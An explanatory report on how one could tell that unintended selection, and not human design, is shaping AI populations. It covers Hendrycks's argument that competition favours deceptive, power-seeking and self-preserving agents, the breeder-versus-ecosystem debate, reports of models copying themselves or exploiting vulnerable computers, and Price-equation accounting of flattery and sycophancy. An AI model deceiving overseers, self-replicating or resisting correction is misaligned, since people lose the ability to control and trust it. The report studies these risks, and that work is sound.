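# Indicators that selection is overtaking human design in AI populations

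## What evolves when AI systems are copied and changed

People and programs copy AI systems, change the copies, keep some and drop others. A company builds the next version of its chatbot from the last one. A hobbyist downloads a model, retrains it on legal texts and posts the result. A firm launches a hundred sales agents and shuts down those that lose money. After many rounds of this, the systems in use differ from those at the start. Developers intended some of that difference, but some may arise because certain properties make a system more likely to be copied, whether or not anybody wanted them. This report covers how an observer could tell that, across AI systems at large, the unintended part was outgrowing the intended one.

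In this report, a model is a trained neural network. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, and it usually consists of a model plus instructions, tools and memory. A trait is any measurable property of a model or agent, such as how often it flatters users. A lineage is a series of models or agents in which each one after the first is copied or derived from an earlier one. Fitness is the rate at which people or programs copy a system, deploy it or derive new systems from it, relative to other systems. Fitness does not measure quality, so a mediocre model that many people download is fitter than an excellent one that nobody uses.

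### Three conditions for evolution

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave the standard short statement of what evolution by natural selection requires, reducing Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations, so fitness is heritable. While all three principles hold, the population will change.

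In a 1985 version, quoted in the book chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin instead described heredity as offspring resembling their parents in the trait that varies. This wording is easier to apply to AI because an investigator can compare one trait in parent and offspring without first working out the fitness of either. The conditions are usually called variation, heredity and differential fitness (unequal copying).

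Variation, heredity and unequal copying all occur on Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. The site passed three million models by 2026, according to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026). Those models differ from one another, which is variation. When somebody retrains an existing model, the new one keeps much of what its parent could do, which is heredity. Copying is unequal because most of the models on such sites derive from a few large "foundation" models.

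In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately combined the three conditions. Each population had twenty agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before it gets a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for answering. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or a piece of one) cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The model that rewrote the prompt was instructed only to vary the text. The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had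 no memory.

In the market that penalized errors, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37% to 10%, while output per problem dropped from 309 tokens to 160. The token market did not select on accuracy directly. Accuracy fell because a model that writes out its working gets more sums right but uses more tokens, so selection for shorter output also favored agents that made more errors. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. When the experimenters removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%, though with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. These results therefore give no reason to expect the rewriting step alone to reduce accuracy.

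The result is clean but small. The experimenters picked the task because they already knew that accuracy and length go together. Outside a laboratory, the difficult cases are links between traits that nobody has mapped.

### What offspring inherit, and how they come about

In that experiment, only a paragraph of text was inherited. Real AI systems pass on much more. The most obvious example is a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which anyone with access can copy exactly. System prompts spread too, often inside agent templates, which are ready-made bundles of instructions, tool settings and memory that a user can launch another agent from. A template can stay in use longer than the model it came with, because its owner can switch to a newer model and keep everything else.

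Changes can also be inherited through the program code around a model. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. Training data is another route, because older models now write much of the text that newer ones learn from. Gilestro puts the machine-made share at over 98% in the documented cases of alignment training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves.

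Developers produce offspring from these materials in three main ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, so the child starts as an exact copy of its parent. In distillation, a new model learns from an older model's outputs, so it can inherit behaviour even if the two share no weights and differ in size and architecture. Merging combines the weights of several trained models, commonly by averaging them, so the child has more than one parent.

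Gilestro treats retraining on a single parent's output as asexual reproduction and merging as sexual reproduction, and the comparison yields predictions. Suppose a child learns from *n* samples of its parent's output. A skill that the parent shows rarely may not turn up among the samples, and then the child never acquires it. Measure diversity as the chance that two items drawn at random from a model's repertoire differ. In Gilestro's simplest model, expected diversity shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* in every generation:

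$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

Here *H*₀ is the diversity at the start and *H*ₜ is the diversity after *t* generations. Genetic diversity in a small animal population follows the same rule, through a process biologists call drift.

Fresh real-world data slows the loss of diversity. As long as real samples are a small minority of the training set, the effect depends on their number, not their share. Ten per generation keep about 95% of the original diversity, regardless of how many machine-made samples are in the set. Trained networks follow the formula only roughly. Some spread probability onto items they have never seen and lose diversity more slowly, while others concentrate on their most common outputs and lose it faster. Merging models can restore what one line has lost if another line still has it. In Gilestro's tests, merged language-model specialists outperformed all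 their parents.

Drift complicates the search for signs of selection because it can change a lineage even when no variant has an advantage and nobody has chosen the change. For example, a trait that fades over five generations of models may have faded by chance.

Researchers disagree about how far heredity extends among AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects that advanced AIs may design descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation. Almost any AI system would meet Hendrycks's criterion, so it seems better to treat heredity as a matter of degree and ask how well a parent's score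 on a given trait predicts the child's. Where the prediction is poor, selection on that trait will have little effect on the next generation, even if some systems are copied far more than others.

### Why dog breeders are still in charge

Human design here means that people change a trait on purpose, either by building it in or by picking systems that have it. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse requests for malware, or make ten candidate models and release the one that flatters users least.

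Deliberate choice by people is also a form of selection. Lewontin pointed out that the principle of unequal reproduction does not specify why some variants reproduce more than others. The cause may be drought, faster cell division, or a breeder's choice. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs mate, so dog breeding meets all three conditions while the breeder remains in control. The claim that AI systems evolve is therefore close to trivially true and gives little information about who controls the process. The important distinction is between selection that people direct towards a trait they want and selection that favours a trait without anyone intending it.

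Hendrycks argues that the three conditions, combined with competition, lead to a loss of control. In his account, companies and armed forces that fall behind their rivals cannot be selective about AI systems, so they adopt whatever works and hand over more decisions to it. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, doubt that this follows and compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, call the two situations "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

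An AI developer can have full control over which model to release without intending every trait that comes with it. Early genetic engineering similarly produced pigs with raised growth hormone and better meat, but the pigs also developed serious health problems that their makers had not intended. A single verdict on whether humans control AI evolution would therefore be of little use. The question has to be asked separately for each trait. Answering it requires separating the effect of unequal copying from that of changes between parent and offspring, which can be done with a formula called the Price equation.

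### Where the worry comes from

In 1863 Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. His example of a vestigial organ in a machine was the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. The knob had once been a broad foot that let the pipe stand on a table without scorching it, and it shrank as smokers stopped needing it. Butler called this process "human selection" and thought it was faster than natural selection.

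He also expected the reproduction of machines to stay in human hands, at least until machines had reproductive organs of a kind nobody could yet imagine. This did not reassure him, because people were becoming more dependent on machines by the day and, he wrote, would end up as their domestic animals. The letter closes with a call to destroy every machine. However seriously Butler meant that, his letter distinguishes control over copying from control over where the copying leads, which are easy to confuse.

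Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, discuss how control over copying could pass from people to artificial organisms. When they wrote, the nearest thing to a living program was the computer virus, which changed mainly because human programmers rewrote it. They predicted that people would at first edit the "genomes" of artificial organisms for commercial ends, much as carmakers revise blueprints. Later, control over the genome could move into the products themselves, which would become self-modifying, autonomous tools. Economic incentives would drive the process whether or not scientists studied it. Evolution would then be very fast, because offspring would inherit deliberate improvements instead of depending on chance mutations.

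In this forecast, machines take over design from humans. Blind selection is a different process that could also displace human design, though it can act alongside it. Harris expects both human engineering and earlier systems' success at propagating their descendants to shape future AIs. An AI system that designs its successor well, to a specification people wrote, replaces human labour but still carries out human intentions. However, it removes one of the points at which a person might have noticed an unwanted trait.

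The change Farmer and Belin foresaw has begun in research systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but has not gone far in how resources are allocated. Harris expects humans to decide, at least initially, which AI systems get computing power and hence which lineages grow. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, also judge that people still have considerable influence over which systems are deployed, funded and replicated.

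### The candidate signs

If that influence were slipping, evidence might turn up in several places. The candidate signs fall into four groups, according to what they track.

- Who produces new variants. An observer could measure the share of AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Another sign is the spread of evolutionary search, in which a program generates many variants of a model or a piece of software, scores them and builds on the best.
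- Who allocates resources. AI systems may take over decisions about which models to train, release and retire. Agents may also come to control computing power, the resource that they need in order to run copies of themselves.
- Which systems are in the population. Family trees may develop gaps, so that nobody can establish which model descends from which. Some deployments may have no accountable owner, meaning no identifiable person or organisation that can change or stop the system and answers for it.
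- Which traits result. A trait may shift across many systems although no developer chose the shift. A more demanding sign is evidence that such a trait spread because the systems that had it got copied more.

Only the indicators about traits bear directly on selection. The others track conditions in which undirected selection would have more influence, and all of them could rise while developers still got exactly the traits they wanted. A laboratory might automate nearly all its research and still tightly control what it releases. Developers can also fail to get the traits they want while these other indicators stay low. In the arithmetic market, humans wrote every rule, and accuracy still collapsed even though no one had charged for it.

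No published index appears to combine these signs. Related measures cover power and influence. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite measure of how power is distributed among the actors in the AI industry and those it affects. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, advise organisations to track how large a part humans play in the coalitions that settle decisions. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and society. A population of AI systems could score high on all of these through deliberate human choices alone.

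No measure of selection exists yet, and the closest thing is a proposal to develop one. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to *PNAS*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want organisations to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to the checks they already run on AI systems, so that a regulator could tell when a deployment's capacity to evolve is high enough to require controls on its copying.

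## Breeding, market choice and blind selection

Rana and Singh propose an assessment that would check for five things: agents that start new instances, prompts or code that persist from one instance to the next, ways of changing that material, pressures such as benchmarks or profits, and access to outside resources such as cloud servers. An inspector could use this list to establish that a population can evolve, but not that selection has overtaken design.

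By the simplest definition, selection has overtaken design for a single trait when, over several generations, copying advantages that nobody intended account for more of the change in that trait than changes that people intended. For AI systems in general, the same would have to hold for many traits that people care about, in lineages from many developers. Chance and training accidents count as neither selection nor design. If a new training method happens to increase flattery, for example, developers have lost some control over flattery, but selection did not cause the increase.

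Most of the published argument concerns a more dramatic outcome. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns of an AI ecosystem that would "stop evolving on human terms" and leave people a displaced, second-class species. Much of the dispute is over whether AIs would become selfish in the process. This argument is still the best place to start, because the two sides disagree about what it takes for people to be doing the selecting.

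### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

Hendrycks supports the premise about selection with a story he labels hypothetical. Companies give their agents different goals and limits, so the agents vary. AI is cheaper and more reliable than staff, so companies delegate to it. Overseers check the work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Instructions become vaguer, and agents gain access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose to their competitors. Eventually AI systems develop the next AI systems, many generations pass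 in a short time, and the original designers' intentions no longer matter.

Selection may favor selfish AI agents because they have more options. If one agent is told never to break the law and another is told to avoid getting caught unless the profit exceeds the fine, the second can do everything the first can, plus some illegal things that are sometimes profitable. It will tend to do better, and companies will copy it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation help agents in the same way, and Hendrycks (2024) concludes in *Introduction to ML Safety*, a set of lecture slides, that natural selection makes some misalignment inevitable. A scrupulous developer cannot solve the problem alone, because other developers' less scrupulous agents will outcompete the good ones.

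In biology, altruism can evolve between relatives or between partners who repay favours. Hendrycks expects neither kind to protect people from much more capable AIs. One reason, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, is that involving humans in decisions would only slow such systems down.

The options argument is sound if cheating is still advantageous after the consequences of detection are taken into account. Companies, customers and courts largely determine those consequences, so the argument depends heavily on how strongly people direct the selection. Boudry and Friederich challenge it on this point.

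### Darwinian spaces and domestication

Boudry and Friederich start from a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Populations that score high on such dimensions are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, while others meet Lewontin's conditions only marginally.

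AI development is some way from a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Developers borrow ideas from rival lineages, so lines of descent merge as well as branch. Engineers can also redesign a system wholesale, whereas biological lineages mostly change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to how much intelligent agents direct the process, by influencing which variants arise and which survive. They think the choice of survivors matters more, because an intelligent selector changes what succeeds even when variation is random.

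Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He uses only the minimal conditions for natural selection to show that AIs undergo it, and dog breeding also meets those conditions, but his conclusion that AIs will become selfish requires blind selection, with nobody choosing. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Hendrycks discusses the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, but sets it aside as having little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology, but say the difference is decisive for predicting traits.

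In this account, domestication means that people control reproduction, whether or not what they breed is safe. An army that breeds lethal drones has domesticated them in this sense, as people have domesticated fighting dogs.

This objection exposes a real gap in Hendrycks's logic, but he also expects competition to weaken human direction. Boudry and Friederich reply with historical examples. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became much safer, partly because customers and regulators punish accidents. The security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has a far wider range of uses than a reactor and that its workings are more opaque, but they see no reason why either difference should make AI selfish.

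The aviation example only covers faults that customers notice and dislike, and flattery is a harder case because customers may enjoy it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that the pressures shaping AI would not produce a desire for control, since people select AI for usefulness and submissiveness. But it also attributes sycophancy to that selection, and links chatbots that encouraged users' pathological thinking to cases of psychosis and suicide. Domestication can therefore work as Boudry and Friederich describe and still produce a harmful trait that no developer asked for.

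They agree with Hendrycks about one scenario, in which AI systems become feral by copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If these systems also had a source of variation, blind selection could take over, and the authors think the danger would be grave.

If an AI plans its own successors, its evolution would not be blind, but people would not be directing it either. Lo and Zhao call this agent-directed evolution, because the evolving system partly decides how it improves. Evidence of foresight in selection is therefore not enough to show that people are directing it. Lo and Zhao warn that if such a system's objective is mistaken, greater capability may lead it sooner to the behaviour that objective rewards, without correcting the mistake.

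### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS* in April 2026, and Boudry replied there with a short commentary. In a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he quotes the passages he disputes. According to the main one, breeders selected animals and plants for traits like fur colour, milk or the size of a corn stalk, none of which helps the organism escape, but developers will select AI for cognitive capacity, and superior cognition is what keeps people in charge of their animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that breeding made animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence would make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape.

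Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer. Programmers have selected chess engines for strength for decades, and the engines now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill at a task does not bring a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about whether skill brings the means to dominate, because programming skill, unlike chess skill, is useful for copying software onto another machine.

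Müller and his co-authors also disagree with Boudry about deception. They claim that models already show deceptive competence, which makes it harder for people to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks the models are mostly continuing stories in the style of the human text they learned from, and *Instrumental succession* explains apparent self-preservation in the same way. A trait that begins as imitation could still spread because it helps a system get copied. But Boudry is right that a Darwinian explanation would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. He thinks deception currently lowers fitness, because laboratories retrain models that show it.

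Müller, Steels and Szathmáry offer no such generational record in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026). They discuss what could go wrong before one exists. They argue that even breeders in full control will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. In their view, a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse. Deception could also give a system leverage over people, which could help it gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. They cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting vulnerable computers. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say they make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Citing the precautionary principle, they want policy to address the worst case when the range of expert opinion includes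 the collapse of society.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution also harms people, citing the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. He agrees about outward behaviour, and adds that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

Breeders also got surprises. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Scale makes such surprises more serious in software. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million uses. Ten thousand tests would miss the fault about 99% of the time, and a hundred million uses would then produce about a hundred disasters. A model update can also reach all its users within days, whereas a new potato spreads from field to field. Still, a hidden fault need not help a model get copied. Judging models by their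 outward behaviour weakens human design, but selection gains influence only if the hidden property affects which models people keep.

The two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but still expects some AI to go feral eventually. He compares the result to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither has won permanently.

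### Many breeders or an ecology?

The most useful disagreement for measuring selection is about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors object that the domestication analogy presumes central control. They write that when copying is easy and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which systems spread, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people, often without a plan, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. He adds that having a diversity of breeders makes all AI less likely to converge on one type.

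The disagreement is partly about words. Boudry treats "ecosystem" and "feral" as equivalent, but Müller and colleagues define the ecosystem scenario by the source of selection, an open environment, while "feral" describes who does the copying. People could make every copy of an open-weight model without anyone directing how the population changed. Boudry and his opponents would then both be right, because the models would not have gone feral and nobody would be controlling their breeding.

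Whether independent choices lead to diversity depends on the trait. Dog owners wanted different sizes, coats and temperaments, so the breeds diverged. But if most users prefer an AI model that is cheap and agrees with them, millions of separate decisions will push models in that direction as effectively as a single breeder would, without anyone monitoring the combined effect.

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin first discussed "methodical" selection, where a breeder has a goal, then "unconscious" selection, where people favour their best animals without planning to change the breed, and then natural selection. Shepherds who keep their best herding dogs will, over a century, get better herding dogs. It seems fair to credit the shepherds with that change, since they picked for that trait. If the dogs also became deaf because deafness went along with a popular coat, nobody designed the deafness.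 Boudry's medieval farmers were often unconscious selectors, so calling them breeders means that they chose the parents, but doesn't establish which results they intended.

Müller and his co-authors also ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar. Boudry finds this as empty as saying that poodle genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy. He is right about the beet, because breeders wanted sugar and got it. The question has more force for a chatbot, which talks to the people who decide whether to keep it and so might change what they want, as a beet cannot.

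Selection for engagement is harder to classify. Müller and his co-authors point out that even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement, virality or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that such platforms are human bad actors breeding for profit, like tobacco companies that made cigarettes more addictive. But a company that designs a cigarette to be addictive knows which property it wants, whereas a platform that promotes whichever agents hold users longest intends only a higher score and may not know whether the agents achieve it with good advice, flattery or quarrels.

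A trait does not have to be selfish to spread in this way, as the errors in the arithmetic market showed. The title of Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, is also useful guidance for detecting selection, because an observer who watched only for AIs that cling to existence would miss populations that were becoming less accurate or more flattering.

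The engineer Eric Drexler raises a more basic doubt about whether AI systems are the right thing to count. In an essay that Boudry quotes, Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems under pressure to survive. Many products also consist of several specialised models that the software calls for short tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. Boudry infers that a deployed model has nothing at stake when it deceives somebody, because the outcome does not affect whether it propagates.

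Drexler's description fits the training stage well, but outside it people do copy and discard whole agents, including their prompts, tools and memory. Boudry's inference is also hard to reconcile with his own claim that laboratories retrain deceptive models, since retraining means that behaviour does affect which version survives. Drexler's point does require an investigator to name the unit of selection before measuring anything, because a prompt can spread while the model running it disappears, and a training procedure can remain in use after every model it produced is gone.

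### A working test

"Breeder" and "ecosystem" each bundle together things that can vary separately. Four questions, asked about one trait in one population, pull them apart.

1. Who sets the criteria? The evidence is whatever decides which systems people or programs keep: release rules, a ranking formula, a budget. Where many people choose independently, the investigator has to find out whether their choices favour the same version of the trait.
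2. Who controls copying? This means permission to launch, duplicate and delete systems. If agents can do all of it without supervision, the population is feral, whatever its members are like.
3. Did anyone foresee the trait? The evidence has to predate the change, for example in a specification, the developer's published statement of how its model should behave. An explanation written afterwards does not count. A company may also foresee a side effect and accept it, such as more errors from a cheaper model. That is closer to design than to blind selection, because somebody weighed the cost.
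4. Could people still reverse it? A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Reversal also has to be affordable while competitors keep the trait.

The question about reversal matters even where control looks secure, because domesticated organisms can go feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how this happens in animals and plants, notes that domestication often leaves organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that some have established themselves there anyway. It also notes that people changed domesticated species through unintended effects as well as deliberate selection.

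Selection can overtake design for a trait even while people control the process. Suppose a platform ranks its agents by how much time users spend with them, and the agents become more flattering. People set the criterion, control the copying and can easily change the ranking formula, but nobody foresaw the flattery. If the ranking caused most of the increase in flattery, selection has overtaken design for that trait, though people could still undo it. If these agents spread as downloadable templates, the same trait would be much harder to reverse. If agents began launching the templates themselves, people would also lose control over copying.

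An unexpected trait is not proof of selection, because it may have come from training rather than copying. Telling the two apart requires records of parents and offspring, with the trait measured in both.

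## Measuring selection and deliberate change separately

Chatbots can become more flattering on average because flattering ones become more common relative to the rest, or because individual chatbots become more flattering from one version to the next. Both can happen at once, and one can raise the average while the other lowers it. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that divides the change in any population average into these two parts.

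### The Price equation

Take a population of AI systems made up of several lineages. Lineage *i* has a share *q*ᵢ of the population and a trait value *z*ᵢ, such as the fraction of its answers that flatter the user. Over one generation, each system in the lineage gives rise to *w*ᵢ systems on average. Call this its growth factor, and call the average growth factor of the whole population *w̄*. A lineage that grows faster than average gains share:

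$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

The trait may change too, because developers retrain the model or because something goes wrong when they do. Write *z*ᵢ′ for the offspring's trait value. The population mean then changes by

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i$$

Now imagine that the shares had changed but every offspring had kept its parent's trait exactly. The mean would have been Σ *q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ. Adding and subtracting this imaginary mean splits the change in two:

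$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i (q_i'-q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(z_i'-z_i)$$

The first sum equals the covariance between relative growth and the trait, so the equation usually appears in this form:

$$\Delta\bar z = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\,z\right)}_{\text{selection term}} + \underbrace{\sum_i q_i'\,(z_i'-z_i)}_{\text{transmission term}}$$

The selection term is positive if lineages with more of the trait grow faster than average, and negative if they grow more slowly. The transmission term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by how much each lineage is copied.

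For example, suppose two lineages each make up half of a chatbot population. One flatters users in 20% of its answers and the other in 40%, so the mean is 30%. Their growth factors are 1 and 3, which average 2, so the less flattering lineage shrinks to a quarter of the population and the other grows to three quarters. This alone would raise the mean to 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35%, so selection adds 5 percentage points. Meanwhile, the developers of both lineages cut flattery by 2 percentage points, and the mean ends up at 33%. Both can truthfully report that their chatbot flatters less, even though the population mean has risen.

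If the growth factors and cuts stay the same, selection adds only 0.03 to mean flattery in the second generation and 0.013 in the third. The mean peaks at 0.34 and then starts to fall. Flattery is still just as advantageous, but by the start of the third generation the more flattering lineage already makes up 90% of the population and has little left to displace. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) writes the selection term as the slope of relative growth on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. A small selection term can therefore mean that a trait gives no advantage, or that its rivals have almost disappeared. An investigator who began measuring in the third generation would see flattery falling and might conclude that the developers' changes had outweighed selection from the start.

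Frank also stresses that the equation is a notation for dividing change into parts. It follows from the definition of an average, so it holds whatever causes the change, and no observation could contradict it. It is useful for accounting for change, but it cannot forecast the next generation without further assumptions.

The calculation needs another term if some systems have no parent in the population, such as those running on a new model that a company trained from scratch. Suppose a tenth of the next generation runs on such a model, with a flattery rate of 0.1. The mean would then be about 0.31, and the rise would almost vanish even though selection was as strong as before. Field biologists face this problem with animals that move in from elsewhere. *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change* (Postma, 2026), a study of great tits over several decades, found that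 genetic changes in clutch size, the number of eggs in a nest, were in the direction expected from selection but smaller than expected. Forecasts improved greatly when they included the effect of birds that had arrived after selection acted.

### Splitting the selection term by cause

The selection and transmission terms can each include both deliberate human design and unplanned change. Customers may have moved to the more flattering chatbot because it was cheaper, or a company may have given it more servers because it wanted a more flattering product. Selection adds 0.05 in both cases, but only in the second did anyone intend the increase in flattery. Similarly, a drop of 0.02 in the transmission term could come from careful retraining or from a lucky accident.

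The November 2026 paper *Alignment by Socialization* has a similar limit in its "reward frequency", a measure of how often an agent's environment rewards each action in each situation. This single measure represents training loops, customers who give their next job to the agent that finished the last one, and platforms that cut off rule-breakers. It doesn't show who evaluates the agents or by what criteria, so a human reviewer and an automatic scorer that checks only whether a task got done could produce identical figures.

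Separating the causes requires a record of why each lineage grew. If an investigator can divide relative growth into contributions from different causes, the selection term divides in the same way, because covariances add up. In the example, the two lineages' relative growth factors were 0.5 and 1.5, a gap of 1. Suppose the records attribute 0.2 of this gap to a company that wanted more flattery, 0.4 to a lower price, and 0.4 to a platform that ranks chatbots by how long users stay. Suppose also that nobody at the platform or among the bargain hunters considered flattery. The full account for that generation would then be:

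| Cause | Effect on mean flattery | Did anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company picks the more flattering chatbot on purpose | +0.01 | Yes |
| Lower price | +0.02 | No |
| Ranking by length of use | +0.02 | No |
| Developers' retraining | −0.02 | Yes |
| Total | +0.03 | |

Unintended copying advantages add 0.04. The intended changes partly cancel out, and even their absolute sizes add up to only 0.03. If the same pattern held over several generations, selection would have overtaken design as the larger influence on flattery in this population.

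To fill in such a table, an investigator would need a log of who or what made each copying decision, which rule or score settled it, and which candidates were rejected. Without the rejected candidates, the investigator cannot tell what set the winners apart. For the transmission term, the most useful document is a training target written before training. If a parent flatters at a rate of 0.40, the developer aims for 0.35, and the child comes out at 0.38, then the intended change was −0.05 and something else added 0.03. Developers and platforms hold most of these records.

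Even a complete log would leave a problem with the ranking. Users may stay longer because the chatbot flatters them, or because it also happens to be faster. Frank's version of the equation for several traits can separate these possibilities statistically. For flattery (*z*₁) and speed (*z*₂), it gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},z_1\right) = b_1\,\mathrm{Var}(z_1) + b_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_1,z_2)$$

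Here *b*₁ is the effect of flattery on relative growth among equally fast chatbots, and *b*₂ is the effect of speed among equally flattering ones. The last product is the part of the rise in flattery that came from its association with speed. This calculation needs many lineages, including some that are fast but not flattering, because with only two, every difference between them is confounded with every other.

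A regression can still mislead if it leaves out a trait that matters. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) notes that the philosophers Otsuka and Okasha extended a causal reading of the Price equation using Judea Pearl's counterfactual methods, which are used to work out what would happen if somebody set one variable to a different value. Changing one variable this way is sometimes practical with chatbots. An experimenter could offer the same model with two system prompts that differ only in how much flattery they call for, and count how often people copy each version. Experiments can also distinguish selection from a bias in the modification step that pushes a trait in one direction.

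### What counts as one member of the population

The Price equation applies to any set of things whose shares change, and the same change can fall under its selection term or its transmission term, depending on what is counted.

The clearest case is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats each prompt-answer pair as a member of a population. It defines an answer's growth factor as its probability after an update divided by its probability before, and derives the Price equation exactly from this definition.

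They tested it on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompts included a hint suggesting an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's choice was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The researchers measured sycophancy by how far a wrong hint pulled the model's answers towards it. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, showed almost no sycophancy. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, which probably explains why only models trained with more accurate hints became sycophantic.

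The selection terms summed to within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy under every condition. An answer that goes along with a wrong hint does so whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission term was zero by construction and all of the change among answers was selection.

If we count whole models instead, the model before training is the parent and the model after training is its only child. No model was copied more than another, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the entire rise in sycophancy, which at this level is a side effect of training. Selection among models begins when a developer trains ten of them and releases one, or when customers switch from one chatbot to another.

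Selection during a model's training is easy to confuse with selection among models because researchers use the same vocabulary for both. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces "Trait Selection Decomposition", a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) examines a smaller unit, the computations inside a model that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence through selection. Both could help explain why a child model differs from its parent, but neither measures which models people copy. Frank shows that the same mathematics describes both a population of parameter settings and repeated updates to a single setting, so fitting the Price equation to data is not evidence that a population of models is evolving.

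*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats competition between models separately from its results on which distinctions a single model must preserve to predict text as well as possible. Its claims about competition rest on explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection among lineages.

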